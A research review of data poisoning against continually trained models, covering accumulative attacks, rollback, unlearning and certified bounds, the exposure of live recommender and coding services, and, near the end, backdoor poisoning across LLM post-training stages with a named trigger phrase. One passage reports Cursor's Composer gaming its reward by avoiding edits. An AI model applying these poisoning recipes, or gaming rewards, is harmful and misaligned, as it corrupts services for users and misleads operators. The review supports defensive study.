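The most damaging samples in that study were among the least altered. Adding two entries to a program's list of imported functions lowered the share of malware that the detector caught to 86%, compared with about 93% for heavier changes. The attack depended on wrong labels, and performance stayed stable when the labels were correct. But the attacker was not trying to prepare the model for a later trigger, so the result doesn't show that correct labels would protect a model from accumulative poison.

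### Returning to a saved copy

If the defences fail, the operator can restore an earlier copy of the model, but it has to date from before the poisoning began.

An operator who has kept the trigger batch could use it to estimate when the attack began. They would load each saved copy of the model, apply one update on the trigger batch and measure the change in accuracy. In the federated experiments, the same kind of clean trigger did more damage after longer preparation, so the oldest copies should respond normally and later ones should lose progressively more accuracy. The first copy to show damage would roughly mark the start of the attack, though a few very small early changes might be hard to see. Neither Pang and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues try this.

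The operator would do better to run such a test before the damage occurs, by trying each update on a spare copy of the model, as a federated server could. A drop of 11 points would mean about 110 more errors on 1,000 held-out images, which is easy to notice. Classifying those images would take roughly three times as much computing as the training update, still much less than DSC adds on CIFAR-10. Larger models would need more computing, and each update would take effect after a short delay. After rejecting a trigger, the operator would still need to go back to an earlier copy.

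*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* describes an automatic rollback method for models that learn a series of tasks, each with its own dataset. After each task, the method computes a score from the last two parameter changes, using a formula that removes the effect of earlier tasks. If the score is much higher than its recent average, the method restores the parameters from two tasks earlier, because the score doesn't show which of the last two tasks was poisoned.

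In simulations with 10 poisoned tasks out of 100, the method detected every attack on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, accuracy alone gave no clear sign that anything was wrong.

This method is less suitable for an accumulative attack, in which many poisoned batches arrive in a row and each changes the model only slightly. The score might never rise far above its recent average, because that average would soon be based on poisoned updates. If the program did detect every poisoned batch, it would keep discarding new data and the model would stop learning. The paper gives the same reason for not using rollback when most tasks are poisoned.

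After a rollback, the operator also has to decide what to do with the data that arrived after the restored checkpoint. Replaying the same batches in the same order could recreate the attack. Shuffling them and mixing them with trusted data should weaken it, since the attacker tuned each batch to a particular state of the model. Discarding the batches is safest, and does little harm in these simulations, but in a real service it could mean losing weeks of useful data.

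### Removing the poison without starting again

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of certain training examples without retraining the whole model. Evidence that it works against poison is mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on a ResNet-18 model trained on CIFAR-10, assuming that the owner had already identified all the poisoned data. Success varied considerably with the type of attack. One method maintained test accuracy when removing 2,500 wrongly labelled images, but not when removing 5,000.

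An operator may find only some of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that even retraining from scratch can then fail, because the undetected poison goes back into the new model. Their method works from a partial list of poisoned examples. Unlearning with it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to trace which training examples caused a poisoned model's behaviour. But according to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) concluded that unlearning can't fully clean a poisoned model.

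These methods mainly target backdoors, targeted attacks and wrong labels in fixed datasets, where the poison is scattered among clean examples. An operator who trains on a stream and regularly saves copies of the model can more simply restore a copy from before the first poisoned batch, since the poison has not affected it.

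## What can be proved about the worst an adaptive attacker can do?

Existing proofs don't seem to give a useful limit on the damage that accumulative poisoning can do to a network the size of ResNet-18. Useful limits have been proved for linear models and very small networks, but mostly against other kinds of attack.

A certificate is an upper bound on the damage that any attack in a stated class can do, including attacks nobody has thought of. Experiments can't provide one, because an untested attack might do more damage than those tested. They do give a lower bound on the worst case. If the best known attack lowers accuracy by 5 points and the certificate is 8 points, the worst case is between 5 and 8 points. A certificate of 100 points would be true but useless, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

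Most certificates against data poisoning assume that the attacker finishes tampering before training starts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, by Avinandan Bose and colleagues, presents what they believe is the first general method for certifying robustness against attackers who watch the model and react.

### Training as a decision problem

Bose and colleagues build on the control formulation of Zhang and colleagues, and Laurent Lessard worked on both papers. They describe training as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices with partly random results. It has three parts:

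- The state is the model's current parameters, θ.
- The action is the poisoned data point that the attacker has ready.
- The transition is the next update. With a small fixed probability the model trains on the poisoned point, and otherwise it trains on a random clean one.

The fixed probability represents a large group of users, a few of whom are malicious. The attacker can see the whole training history and choose any point from an allowed set, and tries to maximize the average loss over an infinite run.

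This problem can be restated as a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. The attacker chooses how often each combination of parameters and poisoned point occurs in the long run, rather than choosing actions one by one. For these frequencies to be consistent, the model must arrive at any given parameters as often as it leaves them. Since parameters can take infinitely many values, the programme has infinitely many unknowns, and a computer can't solve it directly.

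Weak duality, a basic result about linear programmes, gives a way around this. Choose any function V that assigns a number to each setting of the parameters. Then

long-run average loss ≤ largest possible value of [loss(θ) + expected V(θ′) − V(θ)]

where θ′ is the parameters after the next update. The maximum covers every possible θ and every allowed poisoned point.

If C is the right-hand side of the inequality, the loss plus the expected change in V is at most C at each step, so the expected total over 1,000 steps is at most 1,000C. The changes in V add up to its last value minus its first. If V stays within fixed limits, dividing by the number of steps makes that difference negligible in a long run, so the average loss is at most C. An adaptive attacker can't exceed this bound, because the inequality holds for every choice they could make at every step.

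### An example with one number

Suppose a program estimates the mean of a data stream with the rule θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1z, where θ is the current estimate and z is the latest value. Clean values follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Each value has a 5% chance of coming from the attacker, who may send any value within 2 of the true mean. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the true mean.

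If V is 6.26 times that squared distance, the certificate is 0.089. The table compares it with the long-run loss in three cases.

| Case | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.053 |
| The attacker always sends the true mean plus 2 | 0.070 |
| The attacker pushes the estimate away from the mean on whichever side it lies | about 0.08 |
| Certificate | 0.089 |

The attacker who watches the estimate does more damage than the one who doesn't, and comes close to the bound. A poor choice of V weakens the bound. With a multiplier of 10 instead of 6.26, for example, the certificate is 0.124, which is still valid. Bose and colleagues limit V to quadratic functions, as here, and use optimisation software to find a good one.

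A defender can also use the certificate to choose training settings. Bose and colleagues look for the settings that minimise

loss on clean data + κ × certificate

where κ (kappa) sets how much the defender cares about attacks. The defender doesn't know in advance what data will arrive, so they average this quantity over similar datasets.

For mean estimation, the setting is the amount of random noise the program adds to each update. Bose and colleagues report that noise chosen this way clearly reduced the error under attack in tests with 20-dimensional data. This is puzzling because independent noise makes the estimate more variable and can only raise the bound in their formula, so a defender who minimised the formula would add no noise. The paper doesn't address this discrepancy.

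### Linear classifiers

For classification, Bose and colleagues train a two-class linear model on the hinge loss, which is zero when an example is on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin and rises steadily otherwise. A regularisation term penalises large parameters, which keeps them within a fixed distance of zero.

An example contributes to the hinge-loss update only if its loss is above zero, so computing the exact bound requires deciding whether each clean example contributes. To make the problem solvable, Bose and colleagues allow fractional answers to these yes-or-no questions and replace products of unknowns with simpler limits. The resulting bound may be looser, but it is still valid.

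They tested the method on pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 network already trained on a separate set of photographs turned each image into features, which they reduced to 30 numbers plus a constant. Only the linear classifier on top learned from the stream. In the MNIST test, they chose the training settings using other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9, then trained the classifier to tell 1 from 7.

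Another test used HelpSteer, a public dataset of chatbot responses that people scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The linear model learned to predict these scores, as a reward model does when developers train a chatbot with human feedback.

In the image tests, the attacker poisoned between 1% and 5% of the data. Bose and colleagues tried three attacks: changing the poisoned point in one large gradient step, changing it in several smaller ones, and flipping the label of an existing example. The loss was consistently below the certificate. They plot the gap but don't give a figure for it. In the HelpSteer test, poorly chosen training settings had high certificates and were also more vulnerable to the attacks.

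All three attacks were fairly simple, and none involved planning over later updates. A gap between the attacks and the certificate could therefore mean either that the bound is loose or that a better attacker could do more damage. Testing an attacker that plans ahead, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why this certificate doesn't cover accumulative poisoning

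The certificate limits the long-run average loss, but accumulative poisoning does most of its damage in a single update. If a model's loss is 0.5 for 999 steps and 3 for one step, the average is only 0.5025. Over an endless run, a single collapse followed by recovery would not change the average.

The method lets the user choose the loss, so the loss could instead measure how much an update on a given trigger batch would harm the model. The certificate would then bound the model's average sensitivity to that batch. This bound would be more relevant, but the attacker only needs the sensitivity to be high once.

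The assumption about poisoning also fits the accumulative attack poorly. The poisoning ratio of about 4.8% in Pang and colleagues' example is within the range that Bose and colleagues tested, but Bose and colleagues assume that each data point independently has a small chance of being poisoned. If that chance is 5%, the probability of 100 poisoned points in a row is about 1 in 10¹³⁰, yet the accumulative attacker can produce such a run at will.

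The third problem is that the certificate covers only linear models, in which the kind of collapse that Pang and colleagues describe is much harder to cause. In the classifier above, one update can move the parameters by at most twice the learning rate and can change the hinge loss on any example by no more than that. The highest learning rate tested was 0.005, so no single update could raise the average loss by more than 0.01. Accuracy could still fall sharply if many examples were close to the decision boundary.

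In one respect, the certificate covers a stronger attacker than the one Pang and colleagues studied. The attacker can give the poisoned point either label and any features within a general size limit, so the point doesn't need to resemble a real image.

### Tracking every parameter the model could reach

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, take an approach that fits the accumulative attack better. They calculate a range for each parameter that is wide enough to contain every value it could have after poisoning. The ranges together form a box, which they update alongside ordinary training:

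1. At the start, each range contains only the parameter's actual value.
2. For each example in the batch, the program calculates the lowest and highest possible value of every entry in the gradient. It considers every model in the box and every change the attacker could make to the example.
3. It combines these limits for the whole batch, assuming that the attacker poisons the n examples that would do the most harm.
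4. It moves the ends of each range outwards or inwards to cover every possible update.

If the attacker can replace examples with anything they like, training has to clip each example's gradient. Otherwise, a gradient could be arbitrarily large and no finite box would contain the result.

Once training ends, the program checks whether any model in the box would misclassify a given test image. If none would, the prediction is certified as correct. The certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check, and no allowed attack can push the model's accuracy on the full test set below it.

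These bounds hold even if the attacker adapts, because each new box contains every model that training could produce from any model in the previous box and any permitted version of the next batch. Whatever the attacker has observed, the batch they choose is one of those versions, so the resulting model is still in the box. The limit on poisoned examples applies to each batch separately and can be as large as the whole batch.

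The guarantee assumes a fixed starting point, fixed training settings and a fixed order of data. These assumptions are reasonable for a stream, since an operator could start from the parameters after burn-in and update the box as each batch arrives. But the guarantee does not cover weight momentum, in which the attacker changes the optimiser's settings.

The method also applies to a single-step drop, because the operator can calculate certified accuracy before and after any update, including the one on the trigger batch. It doesn't account for the accuracy monitor, though, so the bound includes attacks that the monitor would have stopped.

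### How quickly the bounds become useless

The boxes can grow much faster than the range of models an attacker could produce. For example, a one-parameter model might have the update θ′ = θ − 0.1(θ − y), where y is the average label in the batch and the attacker can shift y by up to 0.01 in either direction.

| Updates | True width of the range | Width calculated with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
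| 50 | 0.020 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 276 |

Each update pulls high and low values of θ closer together. The interval calculation doesn't account for this because it treats θ and the gradient as independent. It therefore combines the highest θ with the gradient at the lowest θ, and the error grows by 10% per update.

In a network, the calculation also lets the attacker poison a different set of examples for each parameter, although a real attacker must choose one set for all parameters. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge both sources of looseness. They found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer epochs, and that guarantees were generally weaker for wider or deeper networks. The bounds are also looser for classification with more than two classes.

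Their examples of informative bounds are all fairly small:

- A network with one hidden layer of 50 units predicted household electricity use. The bounds remained informative even when the attacker could alter all 10,000 examples in a batch.
- For MNIST digits, they reduced each image to 32 numbers and allowed only label changes. A method that trains 3,000 separate models gave stronger guarantees in every test, but took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds.
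- For retinal scans, they used a network with two convolutional layers and trained only its final layer on the possibly poisoned data.
- For predicting steering angles from road images, they retrained only the last few layers and again allowed only label changes.

The experiment on retinal scans is the closest to the accumulative attack, because the attacker could alter the images. Each batch contained 6,000 scans. Once the attacker could change about 500 of them by more than 0.02 per pixel, the certified accuracy fell below the network's accuracy before this extra training.

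Pang and colleagues let their attacker change all 100 images in a batch by at least 8/255, or about 0.03, and they trained every layer of a network with 11 million parameters and ten classes. Each of these differences loosens the bounds, so interval bounds for that experiment would almost certainly be vacuous after a few updates.

### Exact answers for very small models

The bounds can be much tighter if they are computed over the whole training run at once. Sosnin and colleagues compared several methods on a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, where the attacker could flip one label. The interval method took about two seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 339.7. Treating all 14 batches as one mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem that includes yes-or-no choices, reduced the total width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

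*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by including the test of the finished model in the same problem. If the solver finishes, it returns the most damaging attack and proves that no allowed attack is worse. However, the solving time can grow extremely quickly with the size of the problem, and the paper reports exact results only for small, linear models.

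They state that their assumptions also cover attackers who adapt. This is true when each example appears once, because training from a fixed starting point on a known order of data is deterministic. Any adaptive strategy then produces one poisoned dataset, and the solver considers all such datasets. But the formulation allows each example only one poisoned version for the whole run. If the stream repeats images, as in Pang and colleagues' simulation, an attacker could alter the same image differently each time it appears. To cover this, the defender would have to enter each appearance as a separate example.

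The same method could, in principle, solve the accumulative attacker's problem exactly for a tiny model, by maximising the drop at the last update while keeping the earlier loss below a limit. The result would show how far the original attack's greedy search falls short of the best possible attack.

### Limits for models that learn one task at a time

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan, asks whether a model that learns a series of tasks can still reach the right answer in the long run. On each task, the model minimises

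loss on the current task + penalty for moving away from the previous parameters

The defender chooses how strong the penalty is in each direction, and the attacker then alters the task's data within a budget. Hu and Duan treat this as a minimax game, in which the defender tries to minimise the highest excess risk the attacker can cause. Excess risk is the error beyond that of the best possible model.

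The results depend on three features of the attack. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total number of tasks, and infrequent if the number of poisoned tasks stays below a fixed limit. An attack is unbounded if the budget per poisoned task grows at least in proportion to the total number of tasks. A shifted attack pushes the data in a consistent direction, while a non-shifted one adds noise that averages to zero.

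| Frequency | Budget | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of reaching zero excess risk |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee of reaching zero excess risk |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Excess risk falls to zero with their detection method |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Excess risk falls to zero, faster than with an earlier method |

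The proof for frequent, shifted attacks uses a model that estimates one number. Suppose the true value is 5, the first estimate is 0 and the attacker adds 1 to every observation. If the penalty is weak enough for the model to move away from 0, its estimate approaches 6. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also keeps the estimate from ever reaching 5 on clean data.

The theorem is fairly narrow, though the paper's abstract describes it as a fundamental limit. It shows that for some problems, no choice of penalty guarantees success. It doesn't rule out other defences, such as checking the model against trusted data. In the example, an operator with a few clean observations would soon notice that the estimate was too high.

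For non-shifted noise, averaging over T tasks reduces the variance of the noise by at most a factor of T. If the attacker's noise grows in proportion to T, it cancels this reduction and the error never disappears. If the noise stays bounded, the error shrinks, and Hu and Duan derive penalties that protect the directions in which the model is most sensitive. They prove the faster rate only for a special case of linear regression.

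The guarantee for infrequent attacks relies on the paper's method of rolling back suspicious updates. It bounds excess risk in proportion to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total number of tasks. Doubling K makes the bound four times as large, so the guarantee is weak against long attacks. If each batch counts as a task and the attacker poisons 1,000 of them, K² is a million, and the stream would have to be much longer than a million batches for the bound to be small.

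There are other reasons this guarantee doesn't cover the accumulative attack. It applies to linear regression in which the attacker alters labels, not images. The proof also assumes that the attacker can't see the next task's inputs when choosing the poison, but an accumulative attacker has the trigger batch from the start. Because the theory is about the error after a long series of tasks, a model could collapse at the trigger, recover later and still satisfy the guarantee.

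## Which systems in use could be attacked this way?

Many services train models on live data, and some pass the results on to users within minutes. An ordinary user has far less access than the attacker in Pang and colleagues' experiments, but an insider, or someone who had broken into the data pipeline, would come much closer. No accumulative attack on a deployed system appears to be on record.

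### Services that train on live data

Recommendation services are the clearest examples. They usually keep two copies of a model. One trains on what users do, and the other chooses what to show them and regularly receives new parameters from the training copy. *Monolith* (2022), which describes a recommender built at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, argues that the interval between these transfers should be as short as possible. The table lists how often some newer systems update.

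| Service | What the model learns from | How often users get an update |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram Reels, early ranking stage | Users' activity and newly posted videos | Every 15 seconds, for the stored descriptions of videos |
| Yandex Music | Plays, skips and likes | Every 10 minutes |
| Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor's Composer, a coding assistant | Users' responses to its work | As often as every five hours |

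The Instagram figure comes from *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that has run in production since late 2025. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) covers the Yandex model, which the company tested on live traffic from its smart speakers. In Yandex's system, a user's action takes a median of 45 minutes to affect the model that serves recommendations. *TAGR* (2026) describes similar continual training for live-stream advertising on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, in a system with more than 400 million daily users.

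These services resemble the simulated streams in important ways. According to *Rec-Distill* (2026), industrial recommenders generally go through batch training and then streaming training, which matches the simulations' burn-in phase and stream. *Inherit4Rec* (2026) describes models that receive one batch of user activity per time window, so the data arrives roughly in order. But a live service keeps receiving new data, whereas the simulations reused the same 50,000 images.

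Language models rarely learn from streamed data. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain called their own training method unusual in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). They wrote that most other providers used static datasets or paid labelers and released new models every few months.

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning. Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better* says this is on by default. An older Google help page describes "ephemeral learning", in which a speech model may learn from a user's audio while transcribing it.

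Operators of spam and fraud filters publish less about their training schedules, probably because the details would help spammers and fraudsters. This makes it hard to compare those systems with the simulations.

### Can an outsider see the model?

Recommendation companies generally keep their models' current parameters private. X has been more open than most, but its first code release in January 2026 left out the ranking model's parameters and training data, as heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reported. In May, X (2026) added a small pre-trained version. The production model is larger and keeps training, so an attacker could use the released version only as a fixed substitute for it.

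Some attacks work well with a substitute model, including the data-ordering attacks of Shumailov and colleagues. The accumulative attack probably depends more on having the target model itself, because the attacker needs to know how two gradients will change at that model's current parameters. Zhu and colleagues tried older copies of the same network, but neither they nor Pang and colleagues tested a smaller model trained separately.

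Federated learning reveals more to outsiders, because someone who has modified the software on their own phone could read the model it receives. But the federated version of the attack also requires access to the other phones' updates, which that person still wouldn't have.

Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* says that Gboard combines federated learning with differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much one user's data can affect the result, normally by capping each phone's contribution and adding random noise. The cap would stop one phone from cancelling out all the others, and the noise would partly hide the small, planned changes made in an attack's accumulative phase.

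### How much of the data can one attacker supply?

The published attack intercepts every batch and rewrites its images. An ordinary user can only add their own activity to the stream, and in a large service that activity is a tiny share of the data.

On a service with 400 million daily users, like Kuaishou's advertising system, an attacker running 10,000 accounts, each 100 times as active as an average user, would supply only about 0.25% of the data. The lowest share Pang and colleagues tested was 10%. Their attacker also chose that 10% within every batch, while a service would mix the fake accounts' activity with everyone else's.

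Automated requests are a greater concern. Cursor Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025, or about 33 million in two hours. To supply 10% of the total, an attacker would have to add about 3.7 million, which would take roughly 500 accounts each sending one request per second for the full two hours. The company could easily limit such accounts, but a large user base doesn't guarantee that each user has little influence.

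Models that learn from fewer users are more exposed. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If such a model learned from a few hundred employees, one of them could supply a much larger share of its training data than a single user of the general model could.

The attacker's influence also depends on what counts as training data. On Instagram, the model processes new videos to store a description of each one, but they don't enter the training loss until users interact with them. Posting thousands of altered videos would therefore not be enough to poison the ranking model. The attacker would also need accounts to watch or share them.

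### Would the pixel search work on user activity?

The image attack uses gradients to make small changes to pixel values. Recommendation data consists mainly of discrete events, such as playing or skipping a song, which an attacker can't adjust by small amounts unless the model also records listening time. The attacker would need a different search method, probably one that chose among many possible sequences of actions.

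On the other hand, users of these services control the feedback as well as the input. Cursor Tab shows why this matters. In a simplified example from Jackson and colleagues, the model gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion and −0.25 if they reject it. Training then makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely:

direction of the update = reward × gradient of the log-probability of the suggestion

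By accepting or rejecting a suggestion, the user can therefore choose the sign of its contribution to the update. An attacker who poisons images but can't change their labels doesn't have this control. The real reward is more complicated. The user also doesn't choose the suggestion, but they can choose the code that prompts it.

Recommenders may also use safeguards that were missing from the main image experiments. Yandex clips gradients during training to limit the effect of unusual updates, and filters incoming data for fraud and bots. This filtering could remove many of an attacker's accounts before their activity reached the model.

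### Control over order and timing

An accumulative attacker needs the trigger batch to arrive at the right moment, with known contents. Yandex's pipeline makes this difficult for an ordinary user:

1. The pipeline groups a user's actions into a session and waits at least 15 minutes before turning it into training data.
2. It passes the session through the fraud and bot filters.
3. It rebuilds the user's history as it was when the recommendation was made.
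4. It places the finished sample in a queue for the training program.

A user can choose when to press "like", but not which other users' samples will share the batch. The time an event takes to affect the served model also varies. It is more than 45 minutes for half of events and more than an hour for 1%. If the training program made one update per second, a difference of 15 minutes would amount to 900 updates.

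Other services have similar delays. *CS3* (2026) describes a waiting period for user feedback before training, and the whole loop often takes about 30 minutes. Gboard uses federated learning only when a phone is charging, on Wi-Fi and not in use. The phone's owner therefore has some influence over when it is available, but not over when the server selects it.

An attacker who controlled Yandex's queue could avoid most of these problems, because they could see the finished samples, change them and decide when to release them. The search would have to be fast, because the training program normally reads samples from the queue within seconds. Pang and colleagues' search probably took about 25 seconds for each batch of 100 small images. An attacker would need to run many such searches at once against a large service, although altering only some of the data would require less computation.

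### Checks before an update reaches users

In the simulations, the damage is complete as soon as the model trains on the trigger batch. In a service with separate training and serving copies, users would notice nothing until the next transfer between the two. At Yandex this could take up to ten minutes, during which the model might train on many clean batches that could repair some of the damage. Accuracy at the next transfer therefore matters more to users than the single-step drop.

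The delay also gives the operator time to test the model, as Cursor does with Composer. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from user interactions, turns the responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs the new version through a set of coding tests and releases it only if there are no significant regressions. A trigger that badly damaged the model's general coding ability would probably fail these tests. Smaller losses, or failures at tasks the tests don't cover, might go undetected.

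The five-hour cycle would also slow an attacker down. If each cycle made a single update, 100 accumulative updates would take about three weeks. Cursor doesn't publish the number of updates per cycle, so the preparation could be much faster. The attacker would still have to get the poisoned model past the same tests in every cycle.

The Sona report's description of the ten-minute update loop doesn't mention an accuracy test before release, although Yandex may have one. A full set of tests might be impractical in ten minutes, but the operator could still check a small sample for sudden failures.

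Some services limit what live data can change. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) describes a system that trains the full model once a day. For updates during the day, it freezes the shared parameters in one module and changes only lookup tables, which store separate numbers for each item, such as a user or product. Poisoned data that altered one product's entry would have little direct effect on other products' entries in that module. The operator did this to keep the model stable, but it also leaves an attacker fewer shared parameters to prepare during the day.

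### Poisoning of deployed systems

Known attacks on deployed systems have been much cruder than accumulative attacks. Elie Bursztein of Google reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts in a few months to skew Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch after users got it to post abuse. In both cases, the attack relied on many people or accounts pushing the system in an obvious direction, and they didn't need to know its parameters.

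The lack of recorded accumulative attacks is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one. An operator who saw a sudden loss of accuracy might blame a software fault or a bad batch and restore an older model. Organisations also seem to have been poorly prepared, at least a few years ago. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 of them for a study published in 2020, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems.

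Cursor's Composer shows how a model can go wrong gradually without an attacker. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Its editing rate would have fallen sharply if this had continued, but Jackson and colleagues caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. The fault affected a behaviour the company was already tracking, whereas an accumulative attacker tries to keep the tracked measures normal.

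### One poisoned task in a series

In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks, each with new classes, to see whether poisoning one task would also harm the others.

The attacker has no access to the model or to the other tasks and applies standard image effects, such as blur. In the version called BAIT, the attacker alters every image in half of the task's classes. The model can then partly tell the classes apart by the effect instead of by what the images show.

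The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the attacker poisoned the third of five tasks. For comparison, the researchers trained a model on all the classes together, with the same images poisoned.

| Classes tested | Task by task, clean | Task by task, poisoned | All together, clean | All together, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tasks | 62.3% | 43.8% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| Poisoned task | 50.2% | 41.9% | 93.6% | 46.2% |
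| Later tasks | 63.9% | 50.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% |

The poison affected only the classes that contained it when the model learned everything together, but when the model learned one task at a time, accuracy on the clean later tasks fell by almost 14 points. This supports the idea that earlier poison can make later clean training less effective. However, the drop almost disappeared when the researchers switched to another standard training method.

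The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. Altering 80% of the images in the chosen classes did much less damage than altering all of them, so a small number of clean examples seems to help considerably. Mixing stored examples from earlier tasks into later training also weakened the attack. This might work against an accumulative attack too, because each update would then include data the attacker hadn't prepared.

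Monitoring accuracy could easily fail to detect this kind of poisoning. The operator has no data from earlier tasks and takes the validation images for a new task from the same poisoned source. Accuracy on those validation images stayed reasonable even when accuracy on clean test images was much lower. Pang and colleagues' attacker has to evade a monitor that uses clean test data, but a real operator may not have clean test data for a new kind of input.

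Pawlak and colleagues also propose a detector that measures how much each task changes the network's internal features. It caught 80% of the simpler attacks and 60% of the BAIT attacks, with overall accuracies of 92.3% and 86.2%. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been 92% accurate, because 92% of the test tasks were clean.

### Models that adapt while in use

Some models use test-time adaptation, which means they keep updating after deployment on the inputs they receive, without correct labels. For example, a camera system might adapt to fog by updating some of its parameters on foggy images. An attacker can poison such a model just by sending it inputs.

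Tianshuo Cong and colleagues tested this in 2023 with poisoned images they had prepared on substitute models. In one case, ten images reduced accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The attacker didn't need to see the target model's parameters or control a training pipeline, so this attack is more practical than the published accumulative one. However, it was meant to do damage quickly and had no preparatory phase designed to keep accuracy up.

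Models for monitoring device networks also learn continuously. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested five stream-learning methods on traffic recorded from a small network of smart-home devices. They poisoned the data by flipping labels at random or adding noise of up to 10% of each feature's range.

The results for models without a defence varied widely:

| Method | Accuracy on clean data | 40% of labels flipped | All labels flipped |
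|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 5.8% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 5.8% |

The Hoeffding Tree had probably learned almost nothing, which would explain why it looks robust at 40%. Its other scores exactly match those of a program that puts every example in the larger class, if that class made up 94.2% of the data. When all the labels were flipped, it seems to have put every example in the smaller class instead.

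The proposed defence can also perform badly on clean data. For each training example, it adds another one altered by the same kind of attack. When the data is clean, the added examples have wrong labels, and Streaming Random Patches scored only 11.2%. When all labels were flipped, it scored 90.6%, probably because flipping a wrong label again makes it correct when there are only two classes.

This experiment shows that drift detectors, a common safeguard for data streams, can be unreliable. A drift detector, which looks for changes in a model's error pattern, raised 13 alarms for the Hoeffding Tree whether the labels were clean or 40% of them were flipped. The experiment doesn't show whether planned poison would accumulate, because the attacker chose the changes at random and ignored the model's state.

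### Poison in two stages of language-model training

The best evidence that weak attacks can combine across training stages comes from language models. Developers usually take a model that has learned from a large collection of text and train it further in several stages. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned different combinations of these stages:

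- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers.
- In reward-model training, a separate model learns to score answers from pairs in which people have marked one answer as better. An algorithm called PPO then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.
- DPO is an alternative that trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

The attacker wants to plant a backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests when they include the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games." For fine-tuning, they add the phrase to some harmful requests and replace the refusals with harmful answers. For the later stages, they add it to some prompts and swap the better and worse answers.

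The fine-tuning data had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with over 90% of harmful test requests that contained the trigger phrase. Clean training with PPO or DPO then reduced that rate to nearly zero, so an operator testing the finished model would probably conclude that the backdoor was gone.

With PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data also had almost no effect on its own. When the attacker poisoned both stages, the backdoor worked in the larger models (4 to 8 billion parameters). Sanderson and colleagues call the harmless appearance of each separate attack the "single-attacker illusion".

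A likely reason is that PPO can only reward answers that the language model produces. A model that always refuses gives the poisoned reward model almost no harmful answers to reward. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, the language model already produces some, and the high scores keep it doing so. The attack didn't work on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but the caption of a chart showing successful combinations names that model, so one of these statements is probably a mistake.

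DPO doesn't have the same limitation, because the harmful answers can already be in the training pairs. Poisoning those pairs was therefore enough without poisoned fine-tuning, as the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model show:

| Refusals poisoned in fine-tuning | Pairs poisoned for DPO | Success with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
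| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe the combination as additive and say that splitting a 1.5% budget works better than using it all on DPO. But the percentages are of two different datasets, so the same total doesn't mean the same number of poisoned examples. The gain from 92.8% to 100% is also modest. The PPO result is stronger evidence that separate stages can hide a serious weakness.

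Clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO training largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model didn't restore it. A backdoor introduced during DPO survived better.

Poisoning one stage strengthened the effect of poisoning another mainly when both used the same phrase. In a test where two independent attackers used different phrases, the later attacker's phrase had the stronger effect, and combining the two was little different from using that phrase alone. The experiments therefore give more evidence of danger from one attacker who reaches several datasets, or from attackers who coordinate, than from unrelated attackers who help each other by accident.

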